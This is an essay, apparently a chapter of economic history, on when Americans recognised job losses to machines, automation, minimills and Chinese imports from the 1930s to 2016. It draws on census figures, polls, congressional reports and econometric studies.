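In April 1930, a few months into the slump, the census found that few of the unemployed named machines as the reason they were out of work. Enumerators counted 2.4 million people who had no job and were looking for one, and asked each why they were jobless. Only 4.2 percent gave a reason that the census classed as "industrial policy", a category that included the introduction of machines. More than a third gave answers such as "no work". Jerome warned that workers often didn't know why they had lost their jobs, so the category's true share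 was probably higher.

### Washington and the pollsters

Employment recovered more slowly than production after 1933. Van Kleeck (1944) recalled in *Technology and Livelihood* that, as a result, people heard the phrase "technological unemployment" more and more often. The federal government began two large inquiries. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), which ran public works for the unemployed, set up a National Research Project under Weintraub that published dozens of studies of productivity and displaced workers. A separate federal committee concluded in *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937) that inventions both create and destroy jobs, and named the mechanical cotton picker as one of the inventions to watch.

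President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in January 1940 that the country faced the task of "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away". The idea that invention was eliminating jobs had taken about 12 years to spread from union offices and magazines to the White House. In April 1940, a congressional committee under Senator Joseph O'Mahoney held hearings on technology and employment.

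Polls give little indication of when the public began to blame machines for unemployment, even after George Gallup began regular surveys in 1935. Jodie Allen (2010), in *How a Different America Responded to the Great Depression*, summarized 21 Gallup surveys from 1936 and 1937, whose samples overrepresented men, white people and the well off. The results cover relief, public works, unions, immigrants and many other topics, but include no question about machines and jobs. Two in three respondents thought "aliens on relief" should return to their own countries, which suggests at least one rival explanation for scarce work was popular.

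Other polls measured concern about unemployment but not beliefs about its cause. In April 1937, Gallup found that 68 percent wanted a national census of the unemployed. Fortune's *How Much Government Do Americans Want?* (1939) reported that 61 percent wanted Washington to make sure everyone who wanted a job had one. In November 1939, Gallup asked for the most important problem facing the American people, and 24 percent answered "solving unemployment", second to keeping out of war at 47 percent. The published categories, reproduced in *Election 1940*, do not include machines. These polls cannot show whether most people believed in technological unemployment or whether it was mainly a concern of politicians, unions and journalists.

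### Was it the machines or the slump?

Real output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, while unemployment rose from about 3 percent to 25 percent. If machines had caused the Depression, output should have held steady or grown while employment fell. Private non-farm employment recovered from 27.7 million in 1932 to 34.6 million in 1937, then dropped by more than two million in 1938, according to Fortune's *How Can the U.S. Achieve Full Employment?* (1939). A new recession, which most economists blame on tighter government budgets and monetary policy, explains that drop much better than machines do, because employers do not mechanize on that scale in one year.

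Productivity did, however, grow unusually fast. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argued that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. Earlier researchers had missed this partly because the period they studied ended in 1937, when 14.3 percent of the labour force was still unemployed. Productivity figures for a half-recovered economy can mislead because firms have idle plant and underused staff. Field therefore compared 1929 with 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9 percent but military production was still too new for manufacturers to have learned much from it.

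On that comparison, output per hour in private business outside farming rose by almost 3 percent a year. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, credits the completion of factory electrification, new roads and other public works, and industrial research, where employment grew from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940. In an interview with History News Network, Field said the economy produced almost 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929 with virtually no increase in hours worked, so employers in 1941 could have matched 1929 output with nearly 30 percent fewer hours.

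This makes the alarm of the 1930s look more reasonable than it once did. Fast productivity growth helps explain why the recovery brought back so few of the millions of jobs lost after 1929, though not why they were lost. Output had passed its 1929 level by 1937, but the labour force had grown and each worker was producing more, so the old level of sales was no longer enough to employ everyone. Most of the remaining unemployment came from a shortage of demand that government could have filled, and soon did.

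The postwar years are a better test of that explanation than the Second World War, when the armed forces took 12 million people out of the civilian labour market. Unemployment was 3.8 percent in 1948, after those people had come home and while industry still had all the methods it had adopted in the 1930s. Technological unemployment was therefore a false alarm as a theory of mass unemployment, but its supporters were right about how quickly industry was reducing its need for labour.

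Interest in technological unemployment faded after 1940. Econlib's notes on *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate, attribute this to the wartime need for productivity and to economists' turn to Keynes's later theory of demand.

### A new word, 1955

The word "automation" entered common use after the Second World War, when engineers at Ford used it for machinery that moved car parts from one operation to the next. By the mid-1950s people were using it for computers and almost any other advanced machine. Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, wanted a guaranteed annual wage so that employers would gain less by replacing workers.

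Factory workers' opinions depended a good deal on whether they were asked about "machines" or "automation". FEE's *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955), a speech by Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, describes a recent Public Opinion Index survey of more than a thousand of them. They favoured more "new and improved machines" by about three to one but opposed more "automation" by three to two. If everyone had an opinion on both questions, at least a third must have favoured the machines and opposed automation.

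Fairless thought automation and improved machinery were the same thing and concluded that the word "automation" had frightened workers. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the survey allows another reading. A worker could reasonably expect to operate an improved machine but expect automation to run without him. Fairless also argued that the dial telephone had not hurt telephone operators, whose numbers rose by 79 percent in the 1940s. Jerome had already shown that such totals leave out the jobs that higher productivity made unnecessary. The Bell system employed about 25,500 more operators in 1930 than in 1921, but at the old rate of work it would have needed another 69,000.

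Congress held its first hearings on automation in October 1955, when unemployment was a little over 4 percent. A subcommittee chaired by Wright Patman, with O'Mahoney among its members, heard from union leaders, executives and engineers over nine days. The subcommittee was fairly relaxed about automation in its findings, published in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). No witness had opposed automation, and most thought the country was short of skilled workers. The subcommittee expected automation to directly affect only a small part of the labour force. It recommended maintaining general prosperity, supporting education and improving the employment service, and proposed no major new law.

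But the subcommittee warned that a recession could greatly magnify the difficulties of displaced workers, and said it would have to revise its optimistic view if automation began to reduce the chances of finding work for the 750,000 or more people joining the labour force each year. It also named places already in trouble, including Altoona, Pennsylvania, which repaired steam locomotives and had persistent unemployment partly because the railways had switched to diesel.

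### Training, a guaranteed income and a commission

A recession began in 1957. Unemployment, which had averaged 2.9 percent in 1953 and 4.1 percent in 1956, rose to 6.8 percent in 1958 and was still 5.5 percent in 1959. Each recovery seemed to leave more people out of work than the last. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, records that The Nation called the slump the "Automation Depression" and that Time published an article in 1961 titled "The Automation Jobless". President John F. Kennedy said at a press conference in February 1962 that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers.

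The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) divides the experts of the time into "expansionists", who blamed unemployment on weak demand, and "structuralists", who blamed it on automation. Reuther began in the middle and moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs disappeared. The two camps wanted different policies. A tax cut would put people back to work if the expansionists were right, but if the structuralists were right it would mostly raise prices, because employers would soon run out of skilled applicants while unskilled workers stayed unemployed.

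Congress first tried the structuralist remedy of retraining. The Manpower Development and Training Act of March 1962 authorized $435 million over three years to retrain unemployed workers, and was meant mainly for experienced people whose skills had become obsolete. As the economy improved, many of those workers found jobs without help, and Congress and the Labor Department redirected the programme towards young people and the poor.

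The most radical diagnosis came in March 1964, when more than thirty academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Theobald, who had recently written a book advocating a basic income. "The Triple Revolution" described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its term for computers combined with self-regulating machines. It argued that cybernation would break the link between work and income because machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. It also argued that official unemployment figures missed millions of people who had stopped looking for work, and it called on the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

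Johnson had signed a large tax cut a month earlier. Unemployment, which had hardly moved in 1963, then fell for three years running:

| | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment rate | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

Congress had also created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, with Reuther as a member. The commission reported in early 1966 that output per hour had grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947, compared with about 2 percent before the war, but that this faster growth did not explain the high unemployment of the previous decade. Demand had grown too slowly to absorb both higher productivity and a larger labour force. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work", the commission wrote. It still recommended public jobs for people who could not find others, and a minimum income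 for families.

The fall in unemployment supports the expansionists, though less clearly than the table suggests. Charles Killingsworth, a leading structuralist, credited part of it to training schemes and the military draft. The armed forces grew by roughly 400,000 between 1965 and 1966 because of the war in Vietnam. Even if all the extra recruits would otherwise have been unemployed, which is unlikely, the 1966 rate would have been about 4.4 percent, still far below the 1961 rate. War spending was also raising demand by then, so the tax cut was not the only cause. But either kind of spending could reduce unemployment only because employers still wanted the workers.

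Jobs were plentiful, so few people paid much attention to the commission's report. *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now* (Shiller 2019) compares stories about lost jobs to epidemics, because the stories spread while people pass them on faster than others forget them. One of its examples is Theobald, who was briefly more famous than the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson and is now almost forgotten. The comparison describes well how the alarms rose and fell, but the unemployment rate seems to explain the timing. People who worked in or wrote about factories raised the alarm during prosperity, in 1927 and again in 1955. It spread widely only when a slump gave many more people a reason to believe it, and both times it died away once they could find work.

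### Coal miners, dockworkers and cotton pickers

During the national debate about a future without work, three groups of workers were losing their jobs. Soft-coal miners had the largest measurable losses. Mine operators had been replacing hand loading with machines since the 1920s, and in the late 1940s they began buying continuous miners, machines that cut and load coal in one operation.

| Soft coal | 1950 | 1954 | 1960 | 1965 |
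|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 416,000 | 227,000 | 169,000 | 134,000 |
| Output, million short tons | 516 | 392 | 416 | 512 |

Fairless attributed the miners' job losses to falling demand for coal, and in 1955 he was about half right. If output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, the drop in output by 1954 would have eliminated about 100,000 jobs. The actual loss was 188,000. By 1965 output had almost fully recovered, but two-thirds of the jobs were gone. Even the fall in demand was partly technological, since railways had switched to diesel engines and households to oil and gas.

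The miners' union knew that mechanization would eliminate jobs. Its president, John L. Lewis, had argued for decades that the industry should have fewer and better-paid miners, and in 1950 he agreed with the operators to accept mechanization in return for higher wages and payments into a welfare fund. Ordinary miners had little say in this. Patman's subcommittee mentioned coal in 1955 only as one of several industries it would have liked to study. Unemployment among miners drew national attention in 1960, when Kennedy campaigned among unemployed miners in West Virginia, and the Area Redevelopment Act of 1961 directed federal loans and some training to distressed regions. Most of the mining jobs lost between 1950 and 1965 had disappeared by then.

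Dockworkers noticed much sooner. The first modern container voyage left Newark in April 1956 with 58 metal boxes. Cranes could load these in a fraction of the time that gangs of men needed for loose cargo. The Pacific coast union, led by Harry Bridges, began discussing mechanization in 1957, when almost none of the cargo its members handled came in containers. In October 1960 it agreed to let employers introduce machines freely. In return, employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off regular members. New York dockworkers won a guaranteed annual income in the contract that followed their 1964–65 strike. Much of the later decline in dock jobs came through attrition and attracted little national attention.

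Experts had warned about the cotton picker years before it displaced many people. The brothers John and Mack Rust demonstrated a working machine in Mississippi in 1936, and newspapers predicted disaster for southern farm workers. Machines still harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950, but they harvested about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. One machine could do the work of about 50 people.

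It is less clear whether the machine pushed those people out. In 1986 the economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev argued that better wages elsewhere had drawn most of the pickers away, and that planters bought machines to replace them. This fits the 1940s and early 1950s, when northern factories were hiring, but fits the Mississippi Delta of the 1960s less well, because many families there had lost their seasonal work and had nowhere obvious to go.

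The pickers left few records of what they thought was happening. Many were Black sharecroppers whom southern states prevented from voting, and they had no strong union. Officials counted those who moved to Chicago or Detroit as migrants, and if they failed to find work there, officials saw it as urban unemployment. Unemployment among nonwhite Americans was still 7.3 percent in 1966, when the commission reported and most people had stopped worrying about automation. Senators visiting the Delta in 1967 drew national attention to hunger among former farm workers, but press coverage dealt mainly with poverty and civil rights.

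### Dates for the two alarms

| Event | Factories, 1920s and 1930s | Automation, nationally | Soft coal | Docks | Cotton picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement starts | about 1920 | varies by trade | by 1950 | early 1960s | about 1950 |
| Affected workers recognize it | 1927 | by 1955 | by 1950 | 1957 to 1960 | unknown |
| Wider public recognizes it | 1928 to 1933 | about 1961 | about 1960 | no clear date | no clear date |
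| Experts measure it | 1932 to 1934 | 1966 | 1950s | no early estimate | no early estimate |
| Policy begins | 1933 to 1935 | 1962 | 1961 | union contracts, 1960 | never |

As in the British episode, the dates for the wider public are the least reliable. The dates for affected workers mostly show when union leaders spoke up, which may have been before or after their members understood the threat. Counting the first loading machines would put the start date for coal in the 1920s.

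The policy dates for the 1930s are for the national employment service of 1933 and the unemployment insurance in the Social Security Act of 1935. The New Republic had called for both in 1927 to help workers displaced by machines. Congress passed them because of the Depression, so the response was useful even though the diagnosis was mistaken or incomplete. In the 1960s the policy lag was only about a year, but the training programme did little for the miners and pickers, whose work had been disappearing for more than a decade.

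## Factory closures from the 1970s to the 1990s

In 1966, the national commission concluded that automation was not behind the country's unemployment. American factory employment reached a record 19.5 million in 1979. Steel mills, car plants and tire factories then closed across the Midwest, and workers and politicians mostly blamed imports, above all from Japan. Imports did eliminate jobs, especially in the early 1980s. But steel had one of the sharpest falls in employment of any American industry, mostly because steelmakers came to need far fewer workers to make each ton. Much of that change came from a new kind of American mill.

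### More output, fewer workers

An industry loses jobs whenever output per worker grows faster than sales. The economist Eileen Appelbaum gave a simple example in a paper printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation and the Workplace* (1983), a report by a research agency of the US Congress. A firm has ten workers, who make 100 widgets a week. New machinery raises output per worker by half, from 10 widgets to 15, but customers want only 120:

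workers needed = output ÷ output per worker = 120 ÷ 15 = 8

The firm sells 20 percent more and needs 20 percent fewer people. Appelbaum pointed out that it could also keep all ten workers by cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32.

If the same change took ten years, output per worker would grow by about 4 percent a year and sales by just under 2 percent. A factory with 1,000 workers would need about 22 fewer after the first year, and more than that would probably retire or quit anyway. In the same report, two other economists, Louis Jacobson and Robert Levy, described the conventional view that firms adopt new technology slowly, so normal turnover spares most workers from sudden displacement. In steel, however, thousands of workers lost their jobs at once even though the new technology spread slowly.

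### Steel and the minimill

*Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) reports that American steelmakers employed about 500,000 people in 1960 and 100,000 in 2000. Production fell much less, from 130 million tons to 110 million, because output per worker rose from 260 tons a year to 1,100. At the 1960 rate, making the steel produced in 2000 would have taken about 423,000 people. Lower output therefore accounts for at most 77,000 of the 400,000 lost jobs, or 19 percent, and higher output per worker accounts for the rest.

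Traditional "integrated" mills make steel in two stages. A blast furnace turns iron ore, coke and limestone into pig iron, and a second furnace uses oxygen to turn the iron into steel. A minimill skips the first stage by melting scrap in an electric furnace. It can be profitable at a much smaller size, and the average minimill sold less than a quarter as much as the average integrated mill. The first commercial minimills opened in the late 1950s and made cheap products such as bars for reinforcing concrete. Their share of hot-rolled bar grew from 24 percent in 1977 to 81 percent in 2002, but they made only about 15 percent of sheet steel in 1997.

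Collard-Wexler and De Loecker measured the effect of minimills with confidential census records of individual plants from 1963 to 2002. For each plant, they estimated an equation of this form:

log output = a × log labour + b × log materials + c × log capital + productivity

Productivity here means the part of a plant's output that its labour, materials and capital don't account for. Comparing plants by sales would have exaggerated the efficiency of integrated mills, because they made more of the expensive products. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker therefore adjusted for the prices of what each plant bought and sold. They also used each plant's investment to infer how productive its managers knew it to be. This let them correct for managers hiring more when a plant is doing well, and for inefficient plants dropping out of the data when they close. After these corrections, minimills were about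 7.5 percent more productive than integrated mills. The gap was about as large between plants owned by the same firm, so better management at the firms that owned minimills does not explain it.

Productivity in the industry as a whole, counting each plant in proportion to its sales, rose by 22 percent over the period. The study's results divide that growth as follows:

| Source of productivity growth, 1963–2002 | Share |
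|---|---|
| Output moved from integrated mills to minimills | 23% |
| Minimills themselves improved | 28% |
| Weaker integrated mills closed or lost sales to stronger ones | 30% |
| Individual integrated mills improved | 19% |

The first two rows show the direct effect of the new technology, which is about half of the total. (The first row alone accounts for a third of the growth according to the paper's abstract, but 23 percent in the detailed results.) Collard-Wexler and De Loecker also attribute the third row to minimills, which raises the minimill share to 81 percent.

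The third row is harder to attribute to minimills. The argument is that minimills took over the market for bars and drove out the integrated mills that made them, leaving the sheet makers, which were more efficient. Integrated mills that specialized in sheet in 1963 were much more likely to survive until 2002. But that comparison uses only 78 mills, and the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard after controlling for their size and productivity. Imports of bars and sheet rose by similar amounts, which gives the argument some support, since foreign competition does not easily explain why the bar makers did worse.

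A fourfold rise in output per worker is consistent with a 22 percent rise in overall productivity because labour was only about a fifth of steelmakers' costs. Cutting the labour in each ton by three-quarters saves about 15 percent of the total cost, which by itself raises overall productivity by nearly 18 percent.

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker show that nearly all the job losses were at integrated mills, while minimills were adding workers. They did not estimate how many jobs minimills eliminated. Applying their 81 percent to the 400,000 lost jobs would be a mistake, because surviving integrated mills also cut staff for other reasons.

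Integrated steel mills could not be converted into minimills, so the new technology went into separate plants, often in other states and with non-union workers. Steelworkers saw orders and prices fall before their mills closed, but few ever saw the furnaces that were taking their work. Farm labourers in 1830, by contrast, could see the threshing machines that were taking their winter work.

### Blaming Japan

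On September 19, 1977, the owners of Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that they would close most of its Campbell Works in Ohio, eliminating more than 4,000 jobs. Within days, over 100,000 people had signed petitions asking President Jimmy Carter to restrict imports and relax pollution rules. Some local critics blamed the owners, a shipping conglomerate, for neglecting the mill, but hardly anyone mentioned minimills.

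Politicians took up the complaint about imports. Carter set minimum prices for foreign steel in 1978, based on Japanese costs. Japan agreed to limit its car exports in 1981, and President Ronald Reagan negotiated limits on steel from Japan and other countries in 1984. The car workers' union barred foreign cars from the car park of its Detroit headquarters. In June 1982, a Chrysler supervisor and his stepson, a laid-off car worker, fatally beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, near Detroit. A witness testified that the supervisor had blamed Chin for Americans being out of work.

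Many experts blamed imports too. William Cooke, who studied labour relations at Purdue University, wrote in a 1982 paper for the Office of Technology Assessment that a surge in foreign competition had caused the decline in much of American manufacturing.

That view was reasonable for steel in 1982. Figures from the American Iron and Steel Institute, the industry's trade association, show that employment fell from about 450,000 in 1979 to 240,000 in 1984, while shipments fell from 100 million tons to 74 million. At the 1979 rate of output per worker, the drop in shipments would account for about 117,000 of the 210,000 lost jobs, or more than half. Imports grew by nearly 9 million tons in those years, enough to account for about 40,000 of the lost jobs. Most of the remaining drop in shipments came from two recessions and from customers who needed less steel.

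Imports explain less of the later job losses. American steel production grew by about 30 percent between 1982 and 2002, while employment kept falling. The country imported about 38 million tons of steel in 2000, which about 35,000 additional American workers could have made at that year's output per worker.

Foreign competition may also have eliminated jobs indirectly, by forcing American mills to become more efficient. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker tested this by comparing manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1996. Imports' market share rose by 8 percentage points in steel and 15 in the rest of manufacturing, yet productivity grew much faster in steel. From the pattern across industries, they calculated that imports could explain at most a third of steel's productivity growth.

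Job losses from imports were also hard to separate from job losses from technology. Japanese steel mills undersold American ones partly because they had adopted continuous casting sooner, which turns molten steel directly into slabs and saves several steps. Better machinery in Japan therefore caused some of the American job losses from imports.

Federal law gave workers another reason to blame imports for layoffs. Under the Trade Act of 1974, they could claim extra benefits if imports had contributed importantly to their job losses. The government paid about $1.6 billion under this programme in 1980, mostly to car workers. Steelworkers who were laid off because their mill had lost its customers to an American minimill got only ordinary unemployment insurance.

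### Why unions accepted machines

Unions fought imports and closures much harder than they fought machines. In a 1979 study, Doris McLaughlin of the University of Michigan surveyed union officials, managers, mediators and arbitrators about how unions responded to new technology. The most common response was "willing acceptance", and the second most common was initial opposition that gave way to adjustment. Opposition usually disappeared once an employer convinced union leaders that their members would keep their jobs or get something in return. Many of those surveyed thought middle managers were the real obstacle to new technology. Markley Roberts, an economist at the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, summarized the study in a paper for the Office of Technology Assessment. Roberts had an interest in showing that unions did not hold back progress, but McLaughlin's survey also included managers.

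Unions had good reasons to accept machines. Machines that raised output gave them a case for higher wages, and a firm that refused to modernize might close. Unions also had little legal choice, because labour regulators and courts generally let employers decide whether to automate and required them to negotiate only over the effects on workers.

Union contracts show the same priorities. In June 1982, General Electric agreed to give one of its unions six months' notice before closing a plant or transferring work, but only 60 days' notice before installing a robot. Clauses limiting an employer's freedom to move a plant appeared in 22 percent of major contracts in 1966–67 and 36 percent in 1980–81. In 1980, only about 1.2 million of the 6.6 million workers under major agreements had contracts that required notice of technological change.

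The Office of Technology Assessment suggested several reasons why few contracts mentioned technology. Workers may have cared more about pay and trusted managers to keep the firm competitive, or unions may have tried and failed to get clauses on technology. Workers may also not have understood how technology could affect their jobs. If so, some of the "willing acceptance" was a failure to recognize displacement. The machinists' union was one exception, and two of its local branches held long strikes in 1982 over new work rules for computer-controlled machinery.

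Workers whose factories got new machines often liked them. The sociologist Ruth Milkman studied a General Motors car plant in Linden, New Jersey, which installed robots in the 1980s. In *Farewell to the Factory* (1997), she described workers who thought the new equipment had made the plant cleaner and safer, and who saw it as necessary to keep the plant open.

In *Union of Parts* (1991), the political scientist Kathleen Thelen found that German metalworkers and their union were broadly receptive to new technology because they expected firms without it to fail. But they also wanted to share out the remaining work, much as in Appelbaum's example. After a seven-week strike in 1984, they won a cut in the standard working week from 40 hours to 38.5.

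Employment in the West German printing trade fell by 21.3 percent between 1970 and 1977, while output per hour rose by 43.5 percent. If average hours did not change, the industry was producing about 13 percent more with a fifth fewer people. Printers could easily identify the cause because computers were taking over typesetting in their own workshops. In 1978 they went on strike over the change and won an agreement that reserved work on the new systems for skilled typesetters for eight years.

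### What the public thought of technology

Robots attracted plenty of attention in the early 1980s. Time published an article called "The Robot Revolution" in December 1980, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 1981 that unions were seeking protection. In 1982 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called automation a subject "of great concern". It warned that automation could displace workers, though it found that experts disagreed about how many. American factories had fewer than 5,000 robots at the time, compared with more than 2.6 million machine tools in metalworking alone.

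National surveys show no sign that this publicity, or the closures, turned Americans against technology in general. The National Science Foundation sponsored regular surveys on whether Americans thought science and technology were making life healthier, easier and more comfortable, and would bring more opportunities for the next generation. The results below come from the American Institute of Physics and the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science and technology result in more opportunities* (2018).

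| Percent who agreed | 1983 | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 | 1992 | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life is healthier, easier and more comfortable | 84 | 86 | 87 | 84 | 85 | 86 | not given | not given |
| More opportunities for the next generation | not given | 76 | not given | not given | 82 | 81 | 81 | 84 |

Unemployment averaged 9.6 percent in 1983 and 5.6 percent in 1995, yet agreement with the first statement was almost the same in both years. Agreement with the second rose by 8 points between 1985 and 1999, too much to be sampling error in surveys of about 2,000 people. In a 1996 National Science Foundation press release, survey researcher Jon Miller described "nearly two decades of positive assessment".

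These questions are a poor guide to what people thought was happening in factories. Neither mentions jobs, and a laid-off steelworker could sincerely say that technology had made life more comfortable. The second question comes closer, but respondents could take "opportunities" to mean education or better medicine as easily as work. The surveys are good evidence that the deep recession of the early 1980s did not produce a general reaction against machines like that of the 1930s, but they don't measure how many people thought machines were taking jobs.

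### Sixty days' notice

In 1982 the government did not know why factories were closing. Employers reported closures only if they chose to, and Roberts complained that nobody could say whether technology, tax incentives or economic pressure caused most of them. From 1984, the Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly surveyed people who had lost long-held jobs. But it asked only whether their plant had closed or moved, their employer had too little work, or their position had been eliminated. A worker displaced by a machine could have given any of these answers.

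Several European countries already required employers to warn workers. Sweden required six months' notice for layoffs of more than 100 people and Britain 90 days, while French and Dutch employers needed official permission. In the United States, only Wisconsin, Maine and Michigan had laws on plant closures in 1982. Congress passed a retraining programme for displaced workers that year, but the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a bill requiring advance notice in 1985. Reagan vetoed a trade bill in May 1988 partly because it included a notice requirement. Congress then passed the requirement separately as the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which became law that August without his signature.

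The WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site if 50 or more people will lose their jobs. They must also give notice of a mass layoff, which means laying off at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of its workforce. The notice goes to the workers or their union, the state and the local government.

For the first time, the WARN Act of 1988 let American officials and reporters know the place, date and size of many large layoffs in advance. The law does not require employers to state the cause, so an integrated steel mill could give notice of its closure without mentioning imports or minimills. Legislators later proposed requiring employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI.

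The thresholds also exclude most of the ways technology removes jobs. Most of the labour-saving changes Jerome recorded in the 1920s would have been too small to require a notice on their own. Firms also do not have to report jobs they leave unfilled or never create. The record is incomplete even for large layoffs. The General Accounting Office estimated in 2003 that the law covered only about a quarter of the mass layoffs and closures of 2001, and that employers gave notice in roughly a third of the cases it covered.

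### Dates for the factory closures

| Event | American steel | West German printing |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement starts | by the mid-1970s | about 1970 |
| Affected workers recognize it | no clear date | by 1978 |
| Wider public recognizes it | no clear date | no clear date |
| Experts measure it | 2013, productivity only | by 1980 |
| Policy begins | 1982 and 1988 | union contract, 1978 |

The dates for steel refer to displacement by minimills. This displacement could have started as early as the late 1950s, but minimills still made only about a quarter of hot-rolled bar in 1977. Steelworkers knew by then that their jobs were in danger, and blamed imports. Specialists understood the threat from minimills well before 2013. Economists Donald Barnett and Robert Crandall published a book about the rise of minimills in 1986.

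The policy lag for steel can't be calculated without a date for public recognition. The retraining programme came five years after the Youngstown closure, and the WARN Act, which required notice of layoffs, came eleven years after it. Steel employment had fallen to about 170,000 by the time of the WARN Act. Both policies applied whatever the cause of the job losses.

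## Offshoring and Chinese imports, 2000 to 2016

In the 1990s American factories employed about 17 million people, fewer than at the 1979 peak but with no clear downward trend. Then employment fell by a third in ten years:

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, millions | 17.3 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 12.4 |

Recessions in 2001 and 2007–09 explain part of the fall. But the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs also shrank during the expansion of 2002 to 2007, whereas it had grown in the expansions of the 1970s and 1980s.

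Many Americans blamed trade for job losses almost at once, but most economists did not. Economists produced convincing estimates of the damage from Chinese imports only in 2012, after the surge had levelled off, so the public seems to have recognized the damage years before economists did. But Americans had also blamed imports in the 1980s, so they may have been right this time partly because they kept giving the same answer.

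### The 2004 dispute

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $122 billion in 2000 and $330 billion in 2007, all in 2007 dollars. Meanwhile, cheap data links let American firms move call centres, programming and bookkeeping to India and elsewhere. People called this "outsourcing", though the word strictly means buying work from another firm in any country.

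Offshoring became an election issue in early 2004. N. Gregory Mankiw, President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, described it as "just a new way of doing international trade". *US versus Them* (Mansfield and Mutz, 2013) reports that most economists shared his view, but his remarks caused a political uproar. John Kerry, Bush's Democratic opponent, attacked "Benedict Arnold CEOs", a reference to the general who changed sides in the American Revolution.

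Neither side had much data. Forrester Research, a consultancy, had forecast that 3.4 million service jobs might move abroad between 2003 and 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers* notes that the forecast seems to have come from discussions with experts. Even if the forecast was right, it meant losing about 300,000 jobs a year, a small number compared with how many American employers create and destroy each year.

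The Bureau of Labor Statistics already interviewed employers about layoffs of at least 50 people that lasted more than 30 days, and in January 2004 it began asking whether they had moved the work elsewhere. *Mass layoff data indicate outsourcing and offshoring work* (Brown and Siegel, 2005) reported the first year's answers. The table adds later figures from *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing* (Levine, 2010) and preliminary ones from *Extended Mass Layoffs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013).

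| Year | Workers in large layoffs | In layoffs where any work moved | Known to have lost work to a move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 993,500 | 73,200 (7.4%) | 16,200 (1.6%) |
| 2009 | 2,108,800 | 62,000 (2.9%) | 10,400 (0.5%) |
| 2012 | 1,152,300 | 25,000 (2.2%) | not given |

About 3 percent of layoffs recorded in 2009 involved moving work to another location, but most of that work stayed in the United States.

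These figures undercount offshoring. The survey left out small layoffs and small firms, which accounted for 44 percent of employees. It also missed firms that hired abroad instead of in the United States without laying anyone off.

The survey was even less useful for measuring the effect of imports. A furniture maker that closed because shops had switched to Chinese furniture had not moved any work, but it could give import competition as its reason. Employers gave that reason for only 8,064 workers in 2004, under 1 percent of the total. Others may have reported "slack work", which covered 76,643 workers. The bureau withheld the figure for automation under its disclosure rules, probably because very few employers gave that reason. In 2013 it ended the survey to meet budget cuts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013).

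### Comparing local labour markets

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared places instead of asking employers. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. For each zone they calculated how far Chinese imports had grown in the industries where its people worked:

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China) ÷ all workers in the zone

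If imports of Chinese furniture grow by $2 billion, the formula assigns $100 million of that to a zone with 5 percent of the country's furniture jobs. If the zone has 50,000 workers, its exposure is $2,000 per worker. A zone whose factories make goods that China doesn't export has no exposure, however many factory workers it has. Autor and his co-authors could therefore compare places that were equally industrial but made different things.

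Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which creates factory jobs at home and hides the harm from competition. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil. The instrument was the growth of Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales were growing fast in all of them, the growth was probably due mainly to changes in China.

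They found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced factory employment by about 0.6 percent of the working-age population. The next step was to multiply this by the actual growth in imports:

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Chinese imports per worker | $1,140 | $1,839 |
| Estimated fall in factory employment, percentage points | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| Actual fall, percentage points | 2.07 | 2.00 |
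| Share due to Chinese imports | 33% | 55% |
| Cautious estimate of that share | 16% | 26% |

The cautious estimate is that Chinese imports eliminated 1.53 million factory jobs, 982,000 of them after 2000. It counts only the 48 percent of import growth that the study attributed to changes in China rather than to American demand.

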